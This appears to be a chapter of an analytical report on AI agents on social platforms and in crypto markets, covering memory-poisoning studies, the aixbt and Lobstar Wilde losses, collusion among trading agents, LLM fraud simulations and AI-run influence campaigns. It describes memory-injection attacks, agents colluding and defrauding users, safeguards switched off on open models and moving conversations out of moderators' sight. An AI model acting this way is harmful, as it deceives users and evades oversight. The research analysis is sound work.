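Storing many harmless conversations also helps protect an agent. When Yang and colleagues loaded about 50 into memory first, the false text competed with more stored text and came up less often. It affected none of the runs with a system called Letta, but 45% of those with another, Memora. A busy public persona's thousands of stored messages might protect it somewhat, although an attacker could post the false text many times.

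Yang and colleagues also found that false memories can multiply. When an agent follows a planted instruction, the runtime saves a record of what it did. A later search may find both the original text and the agent's own action, which makes the instruction look like an established habit. If the agent works on several platforms, a mistaken payment on X could become a precedent for another on Telegram.

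*MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents without defences and found that a false memory moved the answer towards the attacker's target in 55% to 67% of cases. Memories from other agents or from tools did more harm than those from users, which is a particular risk for personas that share a pool of memory. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that agents designed to save and retrieve more were easier to exploit, so the same feature that makes a persona seem attentive also makes it less safe.

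The highest success rates warrant some caution. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) points out that an earlier attack, which reportedly planted false memories more than 95% of the time, was tested mostly under idealised or controlled conditions. CrAIBench and the 2026 tests also used simulated environments, where no operator was watching and no payment service could refuse a transaction.

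### aixbt's lost ether

On 18 March 2025, aixbt, the agent that comments on tokens on X, sent about 55 ether, worth roughly $100,000, to an attacker. Marino and Juels call this a command injection attack, which suggests that someone fooled the agent with text. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) reports that the person who runs the account, known as 0rxbt, denied this. 0rxbt said the loss was "not a result of agent manipulation" but came from unauthorised access to the dashboard the team uses to run the agent.

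The Block's article quotes this denial, but it also says that the agent paid after two "malicious replies" and suggests that the attacker may have used posts on X to coax it into paying. It adds that nobody had yet published a detailed technical account.

A compromised control panel is the better explanation. It comes from 0rxbt, the only person quoted who could have seen the system's records, and it fits the team's later decisions to pause the dashboard, change servers and move its keys. 0rxbt did have a reason to prefer this explanation, since a token that gives holders access to an agent's analysis is worth less if strangers can persuade the agent to send them its money. But the two accounts may also describe the same event, because someone who controlled the dashboard could have used it to make the agent act on the two replies.

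The loss therefore suggests that the operator's control panel is another channel, with more power than X or Discord. It is weak evidence that a public post can empty an agent's wallet. The money came from what the team called a simulation wallet, used to build model portfolios, but it held real ether. AIXBT, the agent's token, fell more than 21% that day, so the theft probably cost the token's holders money too.

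### Lobstar Wilde's accidental gift

In February 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde gave away a large sum in tokens, though nobody had attacked it. ForkLog reports that on 20 February its creator, OpenAI developer Nik Pash, gave it an X account and a wallet with $50,000 in SOL, and told it to turn the money into $1 million. Strangers then created a token named LOBSTAR, and the agent received about 5% of the supply as a gift.

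A few days later, a user on X asked for 4 SOL, about $300, to treat an uncle who had supposedly caught tetanus from a lobster. The agent sent him all 52.4 million of its LOBSTAR tokens.

The published values of this gift differ because they refer to different times. The tokens were worth about $250,000 at the market price when the agent sent them, and the agent gave the same figure in its post about the mistake. The story then attracted buyers, and the price rose. ITC.ua's *Криптовалютний ШІ-агент помилково подарував жебраку $442 000 замість $350 у токенах Lobstar* gives a peak value of $442,000, which Marino and Juels round to $450,000.

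The recipient sold all the tokens within about 15 minutes but made only about $40,000 because there were too few buyers, according to ITC.ua. A constant-product pool like the one in the FROG example would pay that much for tokens quoted at $250,000 if the pool held only about $48,000. The agent could hardly have sold the tokens for more, so $40,000 is the best estimate of its loss.

Reports also disagree about the cause. Cryptoast's *Un agent IA envoie (in)volontairement plus de 440 000 dollars en cryptomonnaies* suggests a misplaced decimal point, since 4 SOL would have bought about 52,439 LOBSTAR and the agent sent a thousand times as many. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *AI agent Lobstar Wilde accidentally gifts $441K in memecoins to user* (2026) attributes the transfer to a crash, after which the agent still had its wallet but no record of what it owned, and mistook its entire holding for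 tokens it had just bought.

The crash is the more plausible explanation, because an agent that mistook its balance for a small purchase would send exactly that balance. A slip of exactly three decimal places would match the whole balance only by a remarkable coincidence. If the crash was the cause, the fault was missing information in h, the history, rather than false information. Because of that gap, a request on X led the agent to make a payment that nobody could reverse. Even a crude spending cap would have stopped the payment, but ITC.ua quotes Pash advising other developers not to give agents guardrails.

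### Private messages in public posts

Shared memory can also expose true but private information on another channel, even when everyone is using the agent normally. Suppose a follower tells the FROG agent in a private Telegram chat that he has lost most of his savings and will sell all his tokens on Monday. The runtime stores the message, and an evaluator may save his plan as a fact without recording who may see it. If the developer hasn't restricted memory searches to one room, a question on X about who is selling could bring the plan into the model's input, and the model could repeat it in a public reply.

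Patlan and colleagues tested a related attack, which tries to make an agent send the user's name, date of birth and address to an outside site. They ran nine web tasks on Browser-Use, an agent that navigates websites, with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Without defences, prompt injection and memory injection both succeeded more than 80% of the time. Security warnings and markers around outside text stopped most of the prompt injections, but a single false entry in the agent's history still worked in some cases.

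The test is evidence that agents can leak what is in their context, but it doesn't measure how often they repeat private chats in public. It used a site that belonged to an attacker, old models and only nine tasks. An accidental leak would depend more on whether the memory search mixes private and public rooms and whether the model recognises that something was said in confidence.

An agent's passwords and wallet keys are safer than its users' secrets. Patlan and colleagues confirmed that elizaOS keeps keys and passwords away from the model, but the model has to receive users' messages to answer them. An operator can delete a post that reveals a user's secret, but other users may already have copied it.

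## How agents come to act together

Shared memory can spread an error across one agent's accounts, but accounts can also act together without sharing memory. Suppose twenty accounts recommend the token FROG within an hour. One operator may run all twenty personas from a single elizaOS installation. The accounts may instead belong to twenty strangers whose agents use the same model and reacted to the same price rise. Or the agents may have separate owners but collude, meaning they cooperate for their own benefit at the expense of others. For example, they might all promote the token while none of them sells.

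Anyone who wants to stop the posts needs to know which explanation is right. A platform can stop a single operator by suspending the accounts. If the owners are strangers with similar software, suspensions would penalize people who did nothing wrong, and the next price rise would prompt other agents to post in the same way.

### Telling the explanations apart

Matching posts are weaker evidence of coordination when the accounts may have been reacting to the same event. According to Schroeder and colleagues, methods for finding coordinated accounts generally search for activity so similar that independent accounts would be unlikely to produce it. If five independent accounts each mention FROG in 5% of hours, the chance that all five do so in a given hour is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. But if a sudden price rise gives each of them a 60% chance of posting about FROG, the chance that all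 five do so is 0.6⁵, or about 8%.

It helps more to find out who controls the agents and whether each would act the same way without the others.

| Explanation | Who controls the agents | What an agent does when run alone on the same data | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator | One person or organisation | Depends on its instructions | Shared servers, logins, memory or source of money |
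| Shared models and signals | Many owners | The same as before | An agent leaves the crowd when its owner changes its model or data |
| Collusion | Usually many owners | It takes profits that it passed up before | Messages between agents, or retaliation against one that stops cooperating |

Few people can collect all of this. The platform has the login records, and the agents' owners have the models and memories. An outside researcher usually has only the posts and the public ledger. If twenty wallets received their first money from the same address, one operator may have funded them all, but wallets belonging to unrelated customers of the same cryptocurrency exchange can show the same pattern.

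### One operator with many personas

The *Science* article by Schroeder and colleagues, published in January 2026, is about the case of a single operator. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that meets five conditions:

- The agents have lasting identities and memory.
- They work towards shared objectives but vary their tone and content.
- They adapt in real time to engagement, signals from the platform and people's responses.
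- They need very little human oversight.
- They can operate on several platforms.

An operator can already get some of this from elizaOS, which provides lasting personas, shared memory and connectors. Minimal oversight is a stricter condition. Truth Terminal would have failed it however many accounts it had, because Ayrey approved the posts.

The main difference between a swarm of AI agents and older networks of fake accounts is that the swarm can adapt. Older networks repeated the same messages on fixed schedules so that ranking algorithms would treat them as popular. A swarm could try many versions of a message and spread the one that gets the best response. It could also vary the slang, profile pictures and posting times of its accounts so that the accounts are not similar enough for a detector to flag.

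Schroeder and colleagues are mainly concerned about synthetic consensus, in which agents spread a claim across largely unconnected communities and like one another's posts. This makes one source look like many, which can make its claims more persuasive.

Synthetic consensus also damages the wisdom of crowds. The average of many guesses can be better than an expert's guess because individual errors partly cancel out, but only if the guesses are independent. Suppose 100 people estimate a quantity, each with a typical error of 10. The typical error of their average is 10/√100 = 1. If 50 of the 100 estimates are copies of a single guess, the average's typical error rises to about 5, even if nobody intends to mislead.

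The article is a warning by 22 experts and contains no experiment of its own. It cites research on persuasion, bots and past campaigns, but none of that work tested a swarm that meets all five conditions. The experts' number and standing are good reasons to take the warning seriously, but they don't show that such a swarm would succeed. The experts also mention trends that could limit the harm, such as people moving to smaller communities or relying more on established news outlets.

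An operator who owns every account in a swarm may still not fully control what the swarm does. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that agents which adapt locally and only occasionally synchronise with a central program could develop their own norms and abandon the ones they were given.

### Which tactics work best in a simulation

Filippo Menczer, who co-wrote the *Science* article, had already studied fake accounts in a simulation with colleagues at Indiana University. *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics* (Truong, Lou and colleagues, 2024) describes the model, SimSoM. The researchers added inauthentic accounts to a network of follower links between about 10,000 real Twitter accounts.

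At each step, an account posts something new or reshares a message from its feed. The chance that it picks a particular message is proportional to:

appeal × engagement × recency

Engagement is the number of times the account's friends have shared the message. Each message also has a quality score, which does not directly affect whether anyone shares it. Messages from inauthentic accounts always have a quality of zero. The researchers ran the model until average quality settled, then compared the feeds of ordinary accounts with those in a network without inauthentic accounts.

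| Tactic at its highest setting | Remaining quality |
|---|---|
| Infiltration: each user has a 10% chance of following each inauthentic account | Less than 50% |
| Flooding: inauthentic content gets 32 times as much exposure as authentic content | Less than 70% |
| Deception: every inauthentic message has the maximum appeal | About 70% |
| Infiltration combined with either flooding or deception | 40% |
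| All three | 30% |

Menczer, writing in Salon in February 2026, calls infiltration "by far the most effective" tactic. This is right for the settings in the table, but those settings are hard to compare. With 100 inauthentic accounts, a 10% chance of infiltration means the average user follows ten of them, which may be much harder to achieve than a flood of posts. The simulation leaves out costs, so it can't show which tactic an operator with a fixed budget should choose. The flooding and deception runs also used only a 1% chance of infiltration.

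Surprisingly, inauthentic accounts did less harm when they concentrated on influential users than when they sought followers throughout the network. An operator who wants to lower the quality of what everyone sees may therefore do better by gaining many ordinary followers than a few famous ones.

Truong and colleagues also used the model to estimate how many accounts see a message without sharing it, which outsiders can rarely measure on a real platform. Views grew more slowly than reshares, especially for messages from authentic accounts. For cascades of 10 to 1,000 reshares, ten times as many reshares meant about six times as many views for messages from inauthentic accounts and under four times as many for those from authentic accounts.

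SimSoM did not use a language model. Its inauthentic accounts followed fixed rules and could not hold a conversation or change tactics. Menczer argues that AI agents would be better at infiltration because they can talk to a sports fan about the latest game and to a news reader about current events. The persuasion trials make this plausible, but SimSoM treats the chance of gaining a follower as an input, so it can't show how much conversation would raise that chance.

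### Herding among separately run agents

If two developers choose the same language model, market data and trading action, their agents will be nearly the same trader, even with different names and personalities. The agents may then buy and sell together without any contact. Crowding onto the same side of a market in this way is called herding.

Suppose *n* agents each place an order of typical size σ, equally likely to be a purchase or a sale, and the correlation between any two agents' orders is ρ. The typical size of their combined order, after purchases and sales have cancelled out, is:

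σ × √(*n* × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ))

For twenty agents with orders of $1,000, this is about $4,500 if they decide independently, $14,500 if the correlation is 0.5 and $20,000 if they always do the same thing. A small pool can absorb $4,500 fairly easily, but in the earlier example, $20,000 of purchases would raise the price of FROG by 44%.

Identical rules can also turn one sale into a rush. Suppose the twenty agents each own 10,000 FROG and will sell it all if the price falls by 1.5%. The pool again starts with 1,000,000 tokens and $100,000. One agent sells because its owner needs cash, which lowers the price by 2%. The other nineteen agents then sell, and the price ends up 31% below its starting point. The first seller receives $990 and the last receives $700. If the other agents had waited for a fall of 5%, none of them would have sold.

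The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) describes a similar danger in much larger markets. Firms might take increasingly correlated positions because they use the same few models or data sets, or because their own designs have become similar. In a crisis, firms that had invested borrowed money might then have to sell the same assets at once, and each might ignore the effect of its sales on everyone else. The report also says AI could make markets safer, because better risk management might leave fewer firms exposed to a sudden price fall and more customised investments might make their positions less alike.

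The Bank of England was warning about the future, as it wrote that autonomous AI trading models did not yet appear to be in widespread use. A year later, the Bank and its regulatory arm warned that firms were deploying AI in trading and in assessing credit risk, according to *BoE flags AI risks in trading as adoption accelerates* (Jakubowski, 2026). Wider use makes herding more likely, but it doesn't show that herding has happened. The Bank is also concerned with markets that the whole economy depends on, such as government bonds, whereas the collapse of a joke token would hurt its owners but pose little threat to banks.

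A manipulator can exploit herding among agents they don't control. In an example from Patlan and colleagues, one operator runs fake accounts that promote a token, but the agents that buy it can belong to strangers.

### Learning to collude without communicating

Besides herding, trading programs can learn to limit their trading for one another's benefit, even if they can't exchange messages. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studies this in a simulated market. A few informed traders know what an asset is worth. Noise traders buy and sell at random, other investors respond to the price but not to information, and a market maker sets the price. The informed traders profit from the gap between price and value, but their own orders narrow the gap.

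A simplified example shows why traders would gain from restraint. Two traders know that a token is 12 cents too cheap. Each unit they buy raises the price by 1 cent, so if the first trader buys *x* units and the second buys *y*, the first trader's profit is *x*(12 − *x* − *y*) cents.

| | A buys | B buys | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They compete | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| They both hold back | 3 | 3 | 18 | 18 |
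| Only B holds back | 4.5 | 3 | 20.25 | 13.5 |

If A and B are both holding back, A can gain 2.25 by buying more. But if this makes both return to competing, A then earns 2 less per round. After two rounds of competition, A has lost more than it gained, so A does better to keep holding back as long as B would retaliate.

The traders in the simulation used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each keeps an estimate of how profitable every order size is in every situation. It usually picks the order with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another, and updates its estimate after each round:

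new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α determines how quickly new results replace old ones, and δ determines how much future profits count. The traders saw past prices and asset values, but not one another's orders. They still made more than they would have by competing, and did so in two ways.

In markets with little random trading and prices that reflect information poorly, the trading agents learned to retaliate against heavy trading. A price far from its usual level suggests that an agent has traded heavily. The others then trade aggressively too, which lowers everyone's profits and so discourages heavy trading. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial intelligence".

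In noisier markets, or where prices reflect information well, retaliation doesn't work and the traders don't learn it. They hold back because of a flaw in how they learn, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". When a large order loses heavily through bad luck, the trader stops placing such orders and so never learns that the loss was bad luck. After a lucky win, it keeps placing large orders until the luck averages out or a loss leads it to stop. Large orders gradually disappear, and all the traders become cautious.

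Reducing random trading makes it possible to tell the two mechanisms apart. It strengthens collusion based on retaliation, because traders can read prices more clearly, but weakens collusion based on faulty learning, because fewer large orders fail through bad luck.

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion" because it implies a secret agreement, whereas the researchers say there was no agreement, communication or intent. This is a fair point about faulty learning, where no trader responds to what the others do. It is less convincing for retaliation, where traders give up profits now because the others would punish them. Those traders are cooperating in every way that matters to the people they trade with.

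All the informed traders used the same algorithm with the same settings, which Dou and colleagues say makes collusion easier but isn't strictly necessary for it. Sharing a model may therefore encourage collusion as well as herding, and the two can be hard to separate in practice. The researchers describe their work as a qualitative proof of concept. Unlike these traders, a typical elizaOS agent reads about its past trades as text instead of keeping a table of estimated profits, so the study can't show whether such agents would learn to collude.

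### Teams of fraudsters

In *When AI Agents Collude Online*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025) simulated a social network in which 10 malicious agents tried to defraud 100 ordinary users, all of them language models. The malicious agents published posts based on 28 types of fraud, won users' trust in private messages and then asked for money. They could also message each other privately to pick targets and plan.

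With DeepSeek-R1 as the malicious model, 41% of users lost money and 60% of private conversations ended in fraud. When the researchers closed the private channel between the fraudsters, the figures fell to 17% and 35%.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was slightly more successful in conversation, at 64%, but defrauded only 17% of users. Ren and colleagues attribute the difference to DeepSeek-R1's public activity. Its agents wrote 1,548 comments, while GPT-4o's wrote 193, and each comment could bring a fraudulent post back into people's feeds. Other fraudsters commented on 15% of its agents' posts. But activity alone wasn't enough, since Qwen-2.5-72B published even more posts than DeepSeek-R1 and defrauded only 2% of users.

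Fraud succeeded more often in longer conversations. DeepSeek-R1's success rate was 11% when conversations were limited to 5 rounds and 60% when they could last up to 40. A persona that can continue a conversation in another app might therefore succeed more often, although the simulation had only one platform.

The word "collude" in the title needs some qualification because every malicious agent received the same instruction, to trick as many users as possible into sending money. In that respect, they were one operator's team. The agents decided for themselves whether and how to work together, but the experiment doesn't show that agents with different owners and goals would do so.

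Ren and colleagues also kept the number of fraudsters at ten and added users, this time with DeepSeek-V3 as the malicious model:

| Users | Share defrauded | Number defrauded |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12% | 12 |
| 200 | 7.5% | 15 |
| 500 | 1.4% | 7 |

The share fell each time, but the number of victims rose before it fell. Small differences mean little, because the paper reports between 11% and 18% for what appears to be the same arrangement of ten DeepSeek-V3 fraudsters and 100 users. The gap between 41% with the private channel and 17% without it is much larger than that variation.

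### How harm grows with the number of harmful agents

*WolfSociety* (Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of harmful agents and the population size. Its simulated societies had 100 to 2,000 agents, who exchanged messages and traded in one market for 30 days. In the main scenario, harmful agents ran a pump-and-dump scheme, in which they talked up an asset to sell it at a higher price.

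The researchers counted a run as a collapse if the harmful messages spread widely and, on the same day, either the price became badly distorted or the market nearly ran out of buyers and sellers. They set numerical thresholds for each condition in advance, but these apply only within the simulation.

Collapse was rare when few agents were harmful, but became common over a narrow range of harmful shares. For the four population sizes where the researchers could measure this range, an increase of 1.3 to 2.8 percentage points in the harmful share raised the chance of collapse from 10% to 90%. The chance reached 50% when 4.7% of agents were harmful in a society of 100 (about five agents) and when 2.2% were harmful in a society of 2,000 (44 agents).

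Zhang and colleagues summarise the results for all six population sizes with a formula for *K*, the number of harmful agents at which collapse is as likely as not in a society of *N* agents:

*K* ∝ *N*^0.78

Doubling the population therefore raises the number of harmful agents an attacker needs by about 71%. Across all the runs with fixed numbers of harmful agents, doubling the population reduced the severity of the disruption by about 42%, and doubling the number of harmful agents roughly tripled it. In a separate set of runs that stayed below the point of collapse, doubling the number of harmful agents only about doubled the severity.

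Doubling the average number of connections per agent lowered the share of harmful agents needed for collapse by 1.7 percentage points, while making agents follow the messages they received more closely had no clear effect. Reach also mattered in SimSoM, where inauthentic accounts did the most harm by getting more people to follow them.

The researchers also found that the risk of collapse depended on the method of attack. It rose sharply when accounts with a large audience promoted an asset, and when agents placed fake orders. They found no sharp rise from wash trading, in which traders create false activity by dealing with themselves or each other, even when 12% of agents took part.

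In *WolfSociety*, simple rules controlled most of the agents and language models controlled the rest. When the researchers replaced the language models with rules too, the estimated thresholds hardly changed, so the results probably depend more on the design of the market and the network than on AI. The rules-only version had fewer runs and left out the largest society, and its evidence was too weak to show that population size had an effect.

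### From simulations to real platforms

Ren and colleagues' results depended heavily on which language model played the victims. With DeepSeek-V3 as the fraudster, 11% of users lost money when Qwen-2.5-32B played them, 4% when the larger Qwen-2.5-72B did, and 1% when DeepSeek-V3 did. Because the rate varied elevenfold with the choice of model, the 41% figure can't be an estimate for people, who might do better or worse. A person can ask a friend for advice, but may also be lonely or desperate for money. The comparison with and without the private channel is more informative because the users were the same in both cases, but the size of the difference could still vary with people.

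The researchers also chose which agents would be harmful, which is a reasonable way to find out what a criminal operator could do with them. Most of the models in the fraud simulation rarely refused, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused only 0.3% of the time, so models of that generation would seldom have refused such an operator. But an agent that commits fraud when told to may never do so on ordinary instructions. Dou and colleagues' traders are better evidence that agents can cooperate without being told to, because each was rewarded only for its own profit.

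Ren and colleagues' basic simulation did not include the safeguards that real platforms use. When they added a monitor that removed suspicious accounts, the share of users defrauded by DeepSeek-V3 fell from 15% to 3%. The monitor caught about three quarters of the fraudsters and no innocent users. Warning labels reduced the share only to 10%. The share fell to 2% when all users warned each other about fraud, and the result was nearly as good when only half of them did.

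A real platform might do better than this monitor because it can also check phone numbers and login records. But the simulated fraudsters could not act outside the platform. A real fraudster could move a conversation from X to Telegram, where X can't read it. A single-platform simulation therefore leaves out a way to avoid moderation that multi-platform agents have by design.

Schroeder and colleagues write that simulation "may be the only reliable window" into how swarms behave, because defenders can't see how the agents make decisions. But a simulation could still be inaccurate, and *If It Looks Like a User* (2026), a paper on simulated moderation, points out that researchers rarely check such models against the results of real interventions. They could fit a model to a platform's data from before a mass suspension of accounts, predict how people's feeds would change, and compare the prediction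 with what happened. The main obstacle is access to the data, which Menczer says researchers no longer have.

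## What has been observed on real platforms

Outsiders know about most real campaigns only through what a platform, an AI company or an unnamed official has chosen to reveal. These disclosures show, at least roughly, how much of the work AI did. But researchers can't rerun a real campaign with fewer fraudsters or without their private channel, as they can with a simulation.

An automated campaign has five stages: getting accounts, building personas, posting, engaging with other users, and adapting when something works or a platform suspends an account. People use "AI-run campaign" for anything from a campaign in which AI only writes the posts to one in which it handles all five stages.

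In 2023, Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer described an early example, the fox8 botnet. Its 1,140 Twitter accounts used ChatGPT to write posts and replies, often to promote suspicious websites. Some accounts gave the network away by posting ChatGPT refusals that included the phrase "as an AI language model". The accounts used stolen pictures rather than AI-generated ones, and showed no sign of learning from people's responses.

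By 2025, AI was choosing what fake accounts did as well as writing their posts. In March that year, Anthropic reported that a commercial service had used Claude to run more than 100 political personas on X and Facebook for several clients. Claude wrote the comments and decided whether an account should like, share, reply to or ignore a post. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their posts went viral.

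### The Iranian and Chinese campaigns

On 18 September 2026, the New York Times reported that AI agents had run influence campaigns for Iran, China and two private companies in Israel. According to a reprint of the article, *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), the operators downloaded Chinese models whose weights are freely available, and in most cases switched off the safeguards against creating fake accounts or manipulating discussions. They used the models to build hundreds of agents, which opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts about politics and current events.

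Most of this comes from US officials who spoke anonymously. They said it was one of the first times that agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage, from creating accounts to coordinating messages. The article's phrase "first-of-their-kind" is a broader claim, and it is hard to reconcile with the service Anthropic had described a year and a half earlier. The article also calls the campaigns crude.

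In a newer development, no company could stop the model. Anthropic can close a customer's account, but as Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the Times, an operator can run an open model on private hardware, where its developer cannot intervene.

The Iranian campaign is the easiest to check because it closely matches a network described in Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published in August. The Times and Meta both describe accounts that posed as Americans in large cities, tagged journalists and politicians, and shared memes and anti-Republican views. The Times reports nearly 80,000 followers, and Meta reports about 79,400.

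The descriptions differ on what AI did. According to the Times, agents created the accounts. Meta reports that the operators hid behind American and Canadian internet addresses and used fake activists, students and graphic designers to manage meme accounts. The only role it attributes to AI is producing some of the content. The network Meta described was small, with 4 Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts, so the "hundreds" of agents in the article must refer to all the campaigns together or to accounts on other platforms.

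The officials may have seen evidence that Meta lacked. A platform can tell that an account behaves suspiciously, but it can't see which program or person controls it. But for now, Meta's report supports only the claim that Iran used AI to make content for this network. The claim that agents ran the network from start to finish depends on the anonymous officials.

Very little is public about the Chinese campaign. The Times article calls it state-backed, and Al Bayan's *الاستخبارات الأمريكية تفكك شبكة «وكلاء ذكاء اصطناعي» إيرانية على وسائل التواصل* adds only that US officials say China had tested the same methods. Without knowing how many accounts it used or whom it targeted, or seeing an example post, nobody outside government can judge how serious it was.

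### IntelEye's 10,000 accounts

One of the Israeli companies was IntelEye, which former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group founded in Tel Aviv in 2023. A US security official told the Times that the company's agents had created thousands of accounts on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X. The accounts commented on discussions of Israel's October election, and some supported Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu while others opposed him.

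IntelEye's co-founder Maor Sellek gave a different account of the first stage. According to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse*, he said the company had bought 10,000 accounts and handed them to agents running on DeepSeek, a Chinese open model. Only about 1,000 of the accounts worked. The agents left comments to increase engagement, and Sellek said they had little success.

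Sellek's version is more believable here, because a company has little reason to invent a purchase that makes its system look less autonomous. Ready-made accounts are also easy to get. Meta found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that had been mass-produced in Pakistan, and believes they were probably being kept for later use, since older accounts look more trustworthy. If IntelEye bought its accounts, the article's general claim that agents opened their own accounts is wrong for at least one of the campaigns.

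Sellek denied that IntelEye runs influence campaigns and called the project defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards. Ynet's *"צבאות הבוטים" של איראן וסין, החשש בארה"ב* reports that he also said the model had picked the topics and written the texts without direct human involvement, and that the company should have told the platforms about the experiment. A Meta spokesman told the Times that the activity looked like a coordinated attempt to create inauthentic accounts on several platforms, and that Meta's automatic systems had removed most of the accounts.

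Posting on both sides of an election fits a research project better than a campaign for a candidate, but it would also fit a company testing a product before selling it or trying to inflame the argument. Warning the platforms beforehand might have spoiled a test of their defences, but IntelEye could have informed them as soon as it finished. Even if the purpose was defensive, the people who argued with these accounts had not agreed to an experiment, and neither had the Reddit users in the Zurich study.

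The admission of little success also needs some caution, because a company accused of interfering in an election benefits from saying that its accounts achieved nothing, and Sellek did not say what he had measured. The 1,000 working accounts are more informative, since they suggest that nine out of ten purchased accounts were useless, whether because the seller delivered bad accounts or because the platforms blocked them.

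### The commercial network in Meta's report

The New York Times apparently learned of the other Israeli campaign from Meta, since it gave no details of its own, according to The Times of Israel's *Israeli firms among those experimenting with AI-powered social media bots*. The commercial operation in Israel that Meta described is unlikely to be IntelEye, although Ynet mentions it right after discussing IntelEye, as if it might be. Meta's list of the countries that the network targeted includes France, the United Kingdom, Togo and Angola, but not Israel.

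Meta believes the operation worked for several clients. It built pages and accounts that looked like local news outlets, religious groups or activists, and supported them with automated fake accounts. Software sent posts to an AI company's model and published the comments it generated, so every comment fitted its post. The operators called this arrangement "Mother-Child". The comments made the main accounts look popular, which can cause a ranking algorithm to show them to more people.

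AI handled the engagement here in a way that fox8 could not manage reliably, but Meta doesn't say that AI chose the clients' messages or set up the main accounts. Press reports made the automation sound more complete. The New York Times quotes Meta as saying that AI is now part of systems that work "with minimal human intervention", but Meta wrote that recent developments "suggest a transition" to such systems, and its sentence ends with "per unit of output". A person who supervises 10,000 comments instead of writing 100 still runs the campaign, despite intervening much less per comment.

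Elsewhere in the report, Meta states that it has not yet seen attackers use agents extensively at scale, and that human, technical and organisational bottlenecks still prevent full automation. Meta has an interest in saying that its defences work, but it doesn't seem to be downplaying attackers' use of AI, since it also reports that every influence network it describes used generative AI in some form.

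### Which stages AI handled

| Campaign | Getting accounts | Building personas | Posting | Engaging | Adapting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fox8 | Unknown | Stolen pictures | Yes | Yes | No sign of it |
| Service using Claude, 2025 | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| Iran, aimed at the US | Yes, according to US officials | Yes, according to US officials | At least partly | Yes, according to US officials | Unknown |
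| China | Yes, according to US officials | Unknown | Yes, according to US officials | Unknown | Unknown |
| IntelEye | Disputed | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| Israeli commercial network | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Unknown |
| "International Burke Institute" | Unknown | Yes | Partly | Unknown | Unknown |

The last row covers a Russian network that invented a think tank, supposedly based in Israel, and an index of countries' actual independence. Its fictional analysts had AI-generated photographs, life stories and research articles, and spoke to the camera in AI-generated videos. Meta calls such characters "full-stack synthetic personas". The network also placed papers by nonexistent authors on real academic hosting sites, where a search engine or another AI model might find them.

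The table's column on real-time adaptation is the emptiest and the most important, because such adaptation is part of what makes a campaign a swarm in Schroeder and colleagues' sense. None of the published accounts shows AI adapting a campaign this way. Campaigns do adapt, but in the clearest examples people seem to have made the changes. Doppelganger, Russia's most persistent influence operation, disappeared from Meta's platforms in late January 2026 and came back in March with a new target, Hungary, which was about to hold an election. Meta also found that organisations behind Doppelganger had started several smaller campaigns with different tactics, and that some of the work went to an outside contractor.

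However, criminals and spies have automated this stage in hacking. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group whose agents tested its malicious software against security products and rewrote it until none detected it. The human operator mostly edited the agents' written procedures.

An influence campaign could use a similar loop, learning from suspended accounts instead of detected software, but the feedback would be worse. A hacker can privately test a program against a security product as often as they like, whereas the operator of a fake account may learn that it looks suspicious only when the platform suspends it. A suspension also rarely reveals whether the name, wording, posting times or internet address caused it.

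### Accounts, followers and engagement

News reports often measure a campaign by whichever number is largest. IntelEye bought 10,000 accounts and had 1,000 working ones. Neither number measures how many people read its comments. Meta reports both account and follower counts for the networks it removed, and the two counts are little related.

| Origin and target | Removed by Meta | Accounts following its Pages | Accounts following it on Instagram | Money spent on advertising |
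|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, aimed at the US | 4 Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts | None reported | 79,400 | None reported |
| Israel, aimed at eight countries | 215 Facebook and 1,044 Instagram accounts, 4 Pages | 32,500 | 248,000 | $100 |
| Russia, "International Burke Institute" | 7 Facebook and 8 Instagram accounts, 9 Pages | 200 | 200 | $6,400 |
| Ukraine and Bulgaria, aimed at ten countries | 72 Facebook and 16 Instagram accounts | None reported | 500 | None reported |
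| France and Spain, aimed at France and West and Central Africa | 8 Facebook and 6 Instagram accounts, 24 Pages | 184,200 | 5,400 | $21,400 |

The fake think tank had the most elaborate AI personas but about 200 followers on each platform. The network run from France and Spain, probably for Russian clients, had nearly a thousand times as many followers on its Pages. Meta says this network relied on local knowledge and advertising, running patriotic ads without political content to build real audiences and then slipping political posts into their feeds. These cases provide no evidence that convincing personas attract an audience, though they may help to keep one.

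Meta counts an account once even if it follows several of a network's Pages, and it counts Instagram followers the same way. This removes some of the double counting described earlier, but adding the Facebook and Instagram figures together could still count someone who follows the network on both platforms twice. Some followers may also be fake accounts. Meta doesn't say how many of the Israeli network's 248,000 Instagram followers were real, and the network could have inflated its following with the same thousand-plus accounts it used to inflate its engagement.

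Engagement is an even less reliable measure when automated accounts were set up to produce it. If 50 of them comment on a post and five real people reply, the post has 55 comments but perhaps only five interested readers. Those five replies don't show agreement either, since a person may comment on a false news story to point out that it is false.

One of the largest networks in Meta's report, with more than 500,000 accounts and Pages, was run to make money. It used AI-generated posts to attract comments, then picked targets for gift-card fraud from the people who responded. A fraudster, like the owner of a small token, can profit from very few people, so a response rate too low to sway an election may be enough.

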